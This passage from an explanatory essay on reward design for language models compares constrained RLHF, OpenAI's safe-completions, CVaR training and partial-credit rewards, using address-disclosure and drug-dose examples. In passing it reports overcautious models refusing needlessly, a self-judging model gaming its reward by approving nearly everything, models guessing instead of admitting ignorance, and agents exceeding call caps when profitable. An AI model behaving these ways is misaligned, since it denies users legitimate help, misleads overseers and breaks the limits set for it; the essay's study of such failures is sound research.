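| Refuses and adds nothing | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Names the street but not the house | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gives the full address | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If h were the whole reward, training would push the model towards giving the full address.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept helpfulness and harm apart. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately on each, and the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They wanted to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, they limited the average instead:

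$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0$$

The developer can raise d to make the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, training uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a price on cost that changes as training goes on:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[ -\mathbb{E}[h] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] + d) \big]$$

The algorithm alternates between updating the model, with h − λc as the reward, and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers λ if the cost is under it.

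With d at 0, the twenty answers about the address satisfy the limit because their average cost is −0.4, even though one of them gives out the address. As λ falls, the model can become more revealing until the average cost reaches zero. The most helpful policy within the limit would suggest the office half the time and name the street the other half, for an average helpfulness of 0.8. At that point λ is 0.1, and both answers earn a reward of 0.8. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) criticizes average limits because they let good outputs offset bad ones. Setting d to 1 would leave only the harmless answers here.

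A Lagrange multiplier therefore still trades helpfulness against harm, but training adjusts the rate of that trade-off until the model just stays within the limit. The developer chooses a tolerable amount of harm instead of the rate. That amount is only as meaningful as the costs used to measure harm. Dai and colleagues' cost model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an extra term that puts the boundary between harmless and harmful answers at zero, so the size of a cost largely reflects agreement among annotators rather than severity.

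OpenAI's method, called safe-completions, multiplies the two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The office suggestion earns 0.7, the street earns 0.45, and both the refusal and the full address earn 0. Multiplying by zero removes all of the full address's reward, however helpful it is.

The third method trains on the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases:

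$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R \mid R \le q_\alpha \,\big]$$

Here R is the reward and q_α is the threshold below which a fraction α of the rewards fall. CVaR is computed from a single reward, so this example uses h − c, which is 1.7, 1, −0.1 and −8 for the four kinds of answer. The average reward over all twenty answers is about 1.06. With α at 0.1, CVaR is the average reward of the two worst answers, the street and the full address, which is −4.05. Improving the sixteen office suggestions would not change that figure. Replacing the full address with one more office suggestion would raise it to 0.45.

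### Safe-completions at OpenAI

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used the product of scores to train GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

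The new reward depends on how safe and helpful the answer is. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or mild one. The helpfulness score is higher if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goal by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The office suggestion helps in the second way, so it earns a good reward without revealing anything.

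Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models in the same way as o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, except that one learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completions. In the other, they compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

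The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model judged the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, while safety was similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. On a four-point scale, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on malicious prompts and by a little on benign and dual-use ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

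Yuan and colleagues had human reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated safety from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as safe.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
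| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety, but the most serious violations fell by a larger proportion than violations overall. In the controlled comparison, the share of unsafe answers fell from 13 to 10 percent, a drop of about a quarter, while the share with the lowest safety rating fell by a third. In the production comparison, the share of unsafe answers fell by a third and the share with the lowest rating fell by half.

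An automated judge also graded the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both comparisons, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were milder.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking's total consisted of 11.0 percent moderate harm and 3.7 percent high harm.

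These are shares of the unsafe answers, which a model could lower just by adding mild violations, but GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts. Its share of moderately or highly harmful answers among *all* answers must therefore have been at least 65 percent lower than o3's. An appendix gives the distribution over all answers for the main set of prompts, and it also shows a shift from severe violations to milder ones. In the controlled comparison on biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model's answers were about half a point more helpful.

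On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment was slightly less safe than the model trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. The formula could encourage mild failures because it gives partial credit for a borderline answer and none for a bare refusal.

### What the product leaves out

Like the gates in rubrics, the product does not rank a severe violation below a useless answer. The full address and the bare refusal both earn 0, even though the address may expose the colleague to a stalker and the refusal only annoys the user. If GRPO sampled a group containing only these two answers, every reward would equal the group's mean, so the update would not discourage the model from giving out the address.

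In practice, the office suggestion closes much of this gap. As long as the model sometimes finds a safe and helpful answer, an answer that gives the full address scores below its group's average, so training makes that answer less likely. This is a good reason for OpenAI to reward indirect help.

The formula works less well when the model can't tell which answer is harmful. Suppose an answer to the nurse's question about the dose earns 1 if it gives the correct dose, 0 if it gives an overdose, and 0.4 if it says "I don't know, but the ward's reference book will have it". A guess then earns more on average than admitting ignorance whenever the risk of an overdose is below 60 percent. OpenAI designed the formula for misuse, where a model can usually work out from the policy which answers break it, so the example is more a reason not to reuse the formula for factual errors than a criticism of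 GPT-5's training. Subtracting a further penalty when s is 0 would break the tie, but someone would have to choose its size.

When the safety score falls between the extremes, multiplying it by helpfulness lets a more helpful answer make up for a violation. An answer that names the street gets a reward of 0.45, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. The product prevents this trade-off only for violations that a judge scores at exactly zero.

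### Training on the worst cases

CVaR training needs examples of success as well as failure, because a model trained only on its worst outputs might never learn to produce good ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already trained on good examples and use every output in the early updates. They then gradually drop the highest-scoring outputs until only the worst fraction α is left.

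One test of risk-averse training used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. The model had to complete film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity, even when the opening was hostile. On the most negative film openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary reward training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The risk-averse model also scored highest on both sets of comments. A model with 6 billion parameters improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the film reviews, though in a single run.

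These scores are averages over the hardest prompts, not over the model's worst outputs, so a model could do better on hostile openings in general and still occasionally produce something terrible. The tail was also wide, since the researchers tested values of α from 0.2 to 0.4, which means the "worst" cases made up at least a fifth of the outputs.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measure the tail more directly. They apply CVaR to the possible answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. They also train one model for many values of α, so that a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. Instead of sorting outputs and discarding the best, they use an equivalent formula:

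$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[ \max(\eta - R,\, 0) \big] \Big\}$$

A small network learns the threshold η for each prompt, and each output that scores below η incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall. For the twenty answers about the address, η can be −0.1. Only the answer that gives the full address scores below that, by 7.9, so the result is −0.1 − 10 × 7.9/20 = −4.05, as before.

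The next table shows results for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. The first two columns of scores are for models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method on the worst 10 or 90 percent of outputs, and the last is for the adjustable model. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Tested on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
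| Harmlessness | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Low toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Low toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

Training on a narrow tail improved the worst outputs on every task. The only drawback was on film reviews, where the score for the worst 80 percent was 0.10 lower. That difference may be noise, because scores on that task varied widely between runs.

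This is fairly good evidence that CVaR training does what it is designed to do. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the harmlessness score doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that said very little could also do well on it. Averaging over prompts still lets a good worst case on one prompt offset a terrible one on another. Nobody has a rule for choosing α, though Liu and colleagues note that other fields set it by regulation or by trying several values.

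### Grading the violations themselves

Limits would be more useful if a reward could also separate mild violations from severe ones. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from several of the researchers behind *Safe RLHF*, defines three levels of harm. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and can be fixed without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, can seriously hurt individuals or affect a group to a limited extent, and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and long-lasting, and requires national or international resources.

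On this scale, a tenfold overdose that killed one patient would probably be rated moderate. The levels suit a developer who worries about attacks on whole populations, but a hospital would need its own levels.

Ji and colleagues labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs and trained a model to predict the level of harm in each. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels at each level that were right, and recall is the share of the pairs at that level that the model found. F1 combines the two.

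| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The overall accuracy of 85 percent sounds better than these figures. It is as high as the best of the three recalls, so it must also include pairs that the model correctly called safe. The model gave the wrong label to 36 percent of the severe pairs. Calling a severe pair moderate is a much smaller mistake than calling it safe, but the figures don't show which happened more often.

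When the researchers later trained chat models, their cost model learned from comparisons and from labels of either harmful or harmless. The reward did not use the three levels.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on the order of severity. The model reads a written safety policy along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. To create the training data, a language model lists the kinds of violation within a category, sorts them by severity, and writes stricter and more lenient versions of the rule. For example, a strict privacy rule might forbid naming a person's street, while a lenient one forbids only full addresses, so an answer that names the street should have a lower safety score under the strict rule.

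The rewritten rules don't always come out as intended, so the researchers test them on real conversations. They keep a pair of rules only if they can be confident that the stricter one catches over 95 percent of what the lenient one catches. They inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the order in 85.

On three test sets, the reward model ordered 78, 76 and 65 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best of the other models reached 65, 64 and 60 percent. Removing the severity-ordered pairs from training lowered the accuracy of a variant of the reward model by 8 to 18 points, so the ordering contributed. However, two of the test sets came from the same rewriting process as the training data. They test whether the model detects a stricter rule, which is related to judging which of two violations does more harm but is a different task.

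Jiang and colleagues then multiplied this safety score by a helpfulness score, much as OpenAI does, and used the product to train a 7-billion-parameter model under five different policies. With one training algorithm, REINFORCE++, their reward model produced the best combined score under every policy. But the models it trained were also less safe under every policy than those trained with a general-purpose Llama model as the reward model. They averaged 0.81 for safety and 4.80 for helpfulness, compared with 0.90 and 3.61 for the models trained with Llama.

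The researchers interpret such results as a fix for models that refuse too much, and a helpfulness score of 3.61 may well reflect needless refusals. But the combined score rose because gains in helpfulness outweighed losses in safety. Anyone who favours limits to prevent that trade-off has reason to be uneasy.

### Differences on either side of a limit

A limit divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable and ignores differences within each group. In an example from *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test for models that control robots, the limit on contact force is 200 newtons. A robot that presses with 201 newtons and one that presses with 500 count equally as violations. The benchmark therefore adds an index of how severe each violation is.

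Treating all unsafe answers alike can also discard information during training. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of r − Cs, where r is helpfulness, s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and C is the penalty. A very large C would amount to a strict limit but makes training numerically unstable, so the method gets a similar effect by editing annotators' comparisons. If annotators found an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one, it reverses the preference. If both answers are unsafe, it drops the pair, so a pair in which one answer names the street and the other gives the full address would disappear from the data.

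Nguyen and colleagues reply that an ideally trained model would almost never give either answer, so it doesn't need to know which is worse. Shen's experiments offer some support for this, because a penalty that ignored the size of a violation worked well. The penalty was a flat 1 for any breach of the rules, whether the model made one extra call or fifty. Such a penalty makes compliance the best choice if it is larger than the most the model could gain by breaking the rules:

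$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}}$$

where each V is the highest reward available by that route. In the address example, the most helpful harmless answer earns 0.7 and the full address earns 1, so any penalty above 0.3 is enough.

The table shows the effect on tasks that cap use of the outside service. A violation is "profitable" if it earned more than any permitted strategy could.

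| Model | Any violation | Profitable violation | Task completed without violation | Work done under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1% | 12.5% | 72.9% | 0.675 |
| Trained on work only | 75.0% | 70.8% | 25.0% | 0.908 |
| Trained with the penalty | 8.3% | 0% | 91.7% | 0.689 |

When the instructions allowed more calls, the model trained with the penalty used them in 93.8 percent of attempts, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the service. On 32 new tasks where the rules on evidence changed partway through, both models did all of the work, but the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, against 53.1 percent for the model trained on work alone.

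The condition on λ assumes that the model can choose whether to break the rule. A model that doesn't know the right dose can choose to avoid an overdose only by declining to answer, so the penalty must be large enough to discourage guessing, like the −599 for an overdose under a fixed penalty.

The argument that an ideal model never breaks the limit is also of little use for models that still do. In Shen's hardest reported variant, an approval message created new obligations partway through the task. The penalty raised the rate of completion without a violation from 27.1 to 62.5 percent, so more than a third of attempts still ended in a violation or an unfinished task. When failures are that common, their severity matters. A developer can keep the limit and grade the violations beyond it, for example by adding a penalty that grows with severity.

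### Rare failures and wrong labels

CVaR handles differences in severity better because it averages the worst outcomes, so the average falls whenever one of them gets worse. But it learns from very few examples. In a group of 64 outputs, the worst 10 percent is about six outputs, and the worst 1 percent is less than one. If a model recommends an overdose once in a thousand answers, only about 6 percent of such groups will contain one, and the rest will have no example of that failure for any method to learn from.

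Developers can respond by deliberately looking for failures. From the second round of training on, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. This adds useful examples to the tail, but the tail then reflects what the attackers thought to try. Liu and colleagues' learned threshold may also help, since the network can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. In most of their tests, the learned threshold did better than sorting and selecting outputs when both methods trained a separate model for each α.

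Wrong labels do more damage under CVaR than under an average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, explain that CVaR can multiply the weight of a case in the tail by up to 1/α. With α at 0.1, a mistake about one of the worst outputs can count ten times as much as in an average. A wrong label can also change which outputs are in the tail. If a judge marks a harmless answer as a disaster, the algorithm trains hard against it, while a real disaster that the judge overlooks may drop out of the tail.

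They quantify the problem for an idealized learner whose loss, compared with the best policy, grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

apart from smaller terms. Here K is the number of comparisons, C is the number that an adversary has reversed, d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term comes from having limited data and the second from the reversed labels. If α falls from 1 to 0.01, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. A stricter focus on disasters therefore demands much cleaner labels.

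One method gives less weight to comparisons involving kinds of output the learner is still unsure about, because a wrong label can shift its estimates most there. The learner sets each weight before it sees the label, so an adversary can't exploit the choice. In tests with four kinds of attack, the method consistently had a lower loss than a version that weighted every comparison equally. But it assumes that the reward is a simple weighted sum of known features, which is far from how a language model judges whether an answer could hurt someone. It is also likely to give less weight to rare disasters, because they are likely to be unfamiliar to the learner.

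## The case for rewarding only correct answers

Wrong labels are much rarer when a program can check the answer, for example by testing whether a calculation gives 500 mg or whether a piece of code passes all its tests. For tasks like these, some developers prefer a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. They then don't have to justify how much worse one error is than another, and an answer's merits can't offset a disastrous error. They also argue that a near miss is still wrong, and that a model which receives a reward of 0.8 for "495 mg" may never learn to answer "500 mg".

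### How a near miss can hold up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out when this happens. They study policy gradient methods, the family of training algorithms that includes GRPO and PPO. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes an answer y up or down by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and J(π) is the average reward. The probability matters because a model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore gain faster than a rare answer with the best reward.

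One of their test cases can be adapted to the dose question. Suppose the model outputs "500 mg" 5 percent of the time, "495 mg" 50 percent, and three different overdoses 15 percent each. The rewards are 1 for the correct dose, 0.8 for the near miss and −1 for an overdose, so the average reward is 0. The push on "500 mg" is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05, and the push on "495 mg" is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. The near miss gains so much faster that the correct dose initially becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward.

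If "495 mg" also earned −1, the average reward would be −0.9. The push on "500 mg" would be 0.095 and the push on "495 mg" would be −0.05, so only the correct dose would gain. Rewarding the near miss less than it deserves can therefore get the model to the correct answer sooner than rewarding it accurately. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. Once a model gives the near miss almost every time, nearly all its outputs earn the same reward, so training changes the model very little.

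Their theory also suggests that fine distinctions between bad answers do little to help a model find the best one. An answer whose reward is below the average generally loses probability, whatever its exact reward. This supports the view that developers needn't grade wrong answers, provided that the model eventually learns the correct answer. If it doesn't, it will keep making errors that affect people.

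The proof assumes that training on one answer has no effect on the others. That is unlikely for "495 mg" and "500 mg", which a model might reach by almost the same calculation. If reinforcing the near miss also makes the correct answer more likely, it need not delay the model in learning the correct answer. Under some conditions, punishing the near miss can even keep the model from ever reaching the correct answer. The delay gets worse if reinforcing one of the two answers makes the other less likely.

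A delay in reaching the correct answer matters less when the near miss that the model is stuck on is still useful. No patient would notice the error in a dose of "495 mg", but a proof with one false step is of no use.

### Half marks for half the instructions

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts, added the same pair of instructions to each, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One pair required the response to begin with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required the response to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the output followed. The all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

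When the untrained model followed one instruction much more often than the other, the partial reward could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, though. According to an appendix, it taught both instructions in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because of tiny differences in how the hardware computes. A developer is therefore choosing between a reward that teaches one instruction and a reward that teaches both or neither, with roughly equal odds. If following one instruction is worth half as much as following both, the two rewards are about equally good on average. The all-or-nothing reward is better if a half-right output is worthless, and worse if a half-right output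 is nearly as good as a fully right one.

In other cases the partial reward worked better. One pair of instructions asked the model to use every standard punctuation mark and to include at least seven names from a list. Another asked it to open with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only the multiples of 7. In these cases too, the model followed one instruction far more often than the other at the start, but the partial reward taught both quickly. The all-or-nothing reward did so only some of the time, and it failed especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

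The starting probabilities are therefore only part of the explanation. An all-or-nothing reward works only if the model sometimes produces fully correct outputs, and a partial reward works only if the model can learn the harder instruction before it settles on the easier one. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported the ones that showed representative behaviour, so their results don't show how often each outcome occurs.

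### Many easy tests and one hard one

When a model writes code, developers can give partial credit for the share of tests the program passes. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary* (2026) that this reward has a "cardinality bias", meaning that easy tests dominate it because there are so many of them. Their training problems had 104 tests on average. In 53 percent of the problems, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy, in that the model's programs passed each one over 80 percent of the time before training.

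In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95 percent, and one hard test with a pass rate of 20 percent. Programs A and B both pass 90 of the easy tests, and B also passes the hard one. The table compares them with the average program under three rewards. The reward in the first row gives one point per test passed.

| | Program A | Program B | Average program |
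|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reward, one point per test | 90 | 91 | 95.2 |
| Reward, more weight on hard tests | 13.50 | 14.17 | 14.38 |
| Reward, corrected for number of tests | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

With one point per test, B scores below the average, so training makes B less likely, even though it solved the part most programs get wrong. Giving the hard test about 4.5 times the weight of an easy one isn't enough to change this. An all-or-nothing reward gives both programs 0.

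The correction divides each test's weight by the number of tests that are about equally hard:

$$w = \frac{e^{-2\rho}}{N(\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the test's pass rate among the sampled programs, and N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The hundred easy tests now share a single weight of 0.15, while the hard test keeps its weight of 0.67, so B's advantage becomes positive.

The full method, VeRPO, adds this partial reward to an all-or-nothing reward for passing the whole suite. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and gave it up to four attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved on five benchmarks.

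| Reward | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| More weight on hard tests | 91.46 | 59.78 | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| Corrected partial reward | 92.31 | 62.12 | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO | 93.14 | 62.52 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

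Wang and colleagues' results for uncorrected partial credit are mixed, though they conclude that it does worse than all-or-nothing rewards. Each uncorrected version did worse on three benchmarks and better on two, and putting more weight on hard tests gained 3.6 points on Codeforces, a set of competition problems.

The corrected reward did better than the all-or-nothing reward on every benchmark, which is strong evidence against rewarding only correct answers. Not all of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain on Codeforces came from partial credit, because the method also favours solutions that take fewer attempts and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With those two changes but no partial credit, the model solved 34.68 percent of problems, so partial credit accounts for about 5.8 of the 8.8 points.

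### When every answer is wrong

Partial credit can help because an all-or-nothing reward often gives the model nothing to learn from. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{0 - 0}{0 + \epsilon} = 0$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so no answer becomes more or less likely. The same happens when every answer is correct, but by then the model no longer needs training on that prompt.

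If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, 53 percent of groups of 64 contain no correct answer and so give no training signal under an all-or-nothing reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with groups of ten, 60 to 70 percent of groups typically gave no signal under this reward, because their answers were either all right or all wrong. Under VeRPO, the share was below 25 percent for most of the training.

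In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model has to quote the relevant passages, reason step by step, give a verdict and, if it rejects the claim, name the type of error. An all-or-nothing reward based on only the verdict did not improve the model's F1 score, which was still below 65 after 350 steps of GRPO. A reward that scored the parts of the output separately raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 69.0 and the share of outputs in the required format from 72 to 100 percent.

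The paper's explanation for the failed run doesn't fit its own formula. The paper describes a group of eight outputs, two of them correct, and says that the advantages nearly vanish. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the two correct outputs have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Advantages vanish only when all the rewards in a group are equal. If the model had the same 37 percent chance of success on every claim, that would happen in under 3 percent of groups. The model may have always been right on some claims and always wrong on others, or the run may have had some other fault.

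The new reward also ranks outputs oddly. It gives about 0.63 to an output with good reasoning and the wrong verdict, but only about 0.28 to one with poor reasoning and the right verdict. Reasoning counts as good mostly if the model has filled in the required fields. Each step earns its points for containing a valid judgement, an explanation of at least ten characters, a quotation of at least five and a part of the claim. A step can therefore get full marks even if it quotes an irrelevant sentence and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

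Training also changed which errors the model made. It wrongly accepted 25.4 percent of unsupported claims, down from 38.5 percent, but wrongly rejected 35.9 percent of supported ones, up from 31.8 percent. This trade-off may suit a hospital but not a newspaper on deadline, and the reward wasn't designed for either of them.

### Credit for being close

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, give partial credit for something that looks much more like severity, the numerical distance between a wrong answer and the right one:

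$$p = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat a - a| \,/\, \max(|a|, 1)}$$

Here a is the correct answer and â is the model's answer. A wrong answer earns 0.10 × p, and a correct one earns between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on how many of the model's other attempts agree with one another. If the correct dose is 500 mg, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Closeness p | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "500 mg" | – | 0.30 to 0.45 |
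| "495 mg" | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| "50 mg" | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| "5,000 mg" | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows are in a sensible order, but the tenfold overdose gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance, because any numerical answer gets a higher reward than giving no number. This does no harm in the school mathematics problems that Jha and Kumar used, because no one's medical treatment depends on the answers.

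In one experiment, a small model with half a billion parameters learned to imitate a larger one. It solved 69.8 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test, when trained with the full method, and 66.3 percent when trained without credit for closeness. Each figure is an average over five runs, so the difference is probably real.

The reason the credit helped is less clear. Jha and Kumar report that about 12 percent of wrong outputs had a closeness above 0.1, which raised the share of outputs with a meaningful reward from 49 to 55 percent. (Their abstract gives the first figure as 38.) Any positive answer less than ten times the correct one has a closeness above 0.1, so most of the wrong outputs must have been far off or contained no readable number, possibly because training cut them off at 192 tokens. The credit may have taught the model to finish its answers as much as to get close.

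The result is also weak evidence about GRPO. In CADENCE, the reward only determines how strongly the model imitates its own output, so a near miss always becomes somewhat more likely. The model also learns from the larger model at every token, even when all its answers are wrong.

A third kind of partial credit is the share of requirements that an answer meets, as in a rubric. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, ask when this is a better training signal than a single pass-or-fail verdict from a language model. Scoring items separately averages out some of the judge's mistakes, but it also rewards incomplete answers. They derive a condition under which the first effect is sure to outweigh the second. For an incomplete answer and a judge that makes no mistakes on single items, it is

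$$\Delta^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

where K is the number of items, Δ is the share of them that the answer meets, and q is the probability that the pass-or-fail judge correctly rejects the answer.

Suppose a checklist has five items. For an answer that meets one of them, the left side is 0.09, so item scores are the safer choice if the pass-or-fail judge wrongly accepts such answers at least 9 percent of the time. For an answer that meets four, the left side is 0.69, so the judge would have to wrongly accept such answers at least 69 percent of the time. Partial credit therefore distorts training most for answers that are almost complete, which is what supporters of all-or-nothing rewards worry about, and their argument is the stronger one when the checker is reliable.

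Partial credit can still work well with an unreliable checker. Dash and colleagues trained on checklist scores from a language model and improved results on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can verify, by up to 11.1 points. But when they let the model judge its own answers without safeguards, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps.

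### Progress is not severity

Most of these partial rewards are meant to help a model learn, but an answer can show that a model has nearly learned a task and still be very dangerous. Suppose a model chooses the right formula and enters the patient's weight correctly, but misplaces the decimal point and recommends 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg. It has learned almost everything it needs, so a developer has good reason to reward the attempt to help it learn the rest. But the nurse has no reason to prefer that answer to "I don't know". A lucky guess of "495 mg" would be safe for the patient even though the model has learned nothing.

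VeRPO's weights show how much the difficulty of a test can differ from the severity of failing it. In the example with 101 tests, the hard test counts as much as about 450 easy ones, which is sensible for a model that needs to learn something new. But if the program calculates doses, the easy tests might cover ordinary adult doses, while the hard one covers a unit that the hospital never uses. Program B fails ten of the easy tests, twice as many as the average program, yet earns nearly three times the average reward. The weights also change during training, because a test counts for less as the model gets better at it, but the danger of an overdose stays the same.

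Knox and colleagues advise keeping the true reward separate from rewards that only make learning easier, and that advice applies here too. A developer could give credit for progress early on, phase it out once the model regularly finds correct answers, and judge the finished model by the severity of its remaining errors. A single reward used for both purposes will sometimes give a dangerous answer, such as a drug overdose, credit for showing progress.

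### A wrong answer or no answer

Developers who reward only correct answers must still decide whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If both earn 0, the reward never favors "I don't know" over a guess.

The simplest remedy is a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −L for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability c of being correct, answering earns c − (1 − c)L on average. This is greater than 0 when

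$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty L | Answering pays if confidence exceeds | Highest acceptable risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

*TruthRL* (2025) used this reward with a penalty of 1, and its models gave fewer false answers than models trained on a right-or-wrong reward. A penalty of 1 is still lenient, since answering raises the expected reward whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

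A heavy penalty applied too early in training can backfire, because "I don't know" may become the kind of mediocre answer that holds up learning. Suppose a model gives the correct dose 5 percent of the time, declines to answer 50 percent of the time and gives each of three wrong doses 15 percent of the time. With a penalty L of 1 for wrong answers, the average reward is −0.4. By Shang and colleagues' formula, the push toward the correct dose is 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07, while the push toward declining is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, almost three times as large. If the model ends up declining every time, every reward in the group is 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, even if the model could have learned the dose with more practice.

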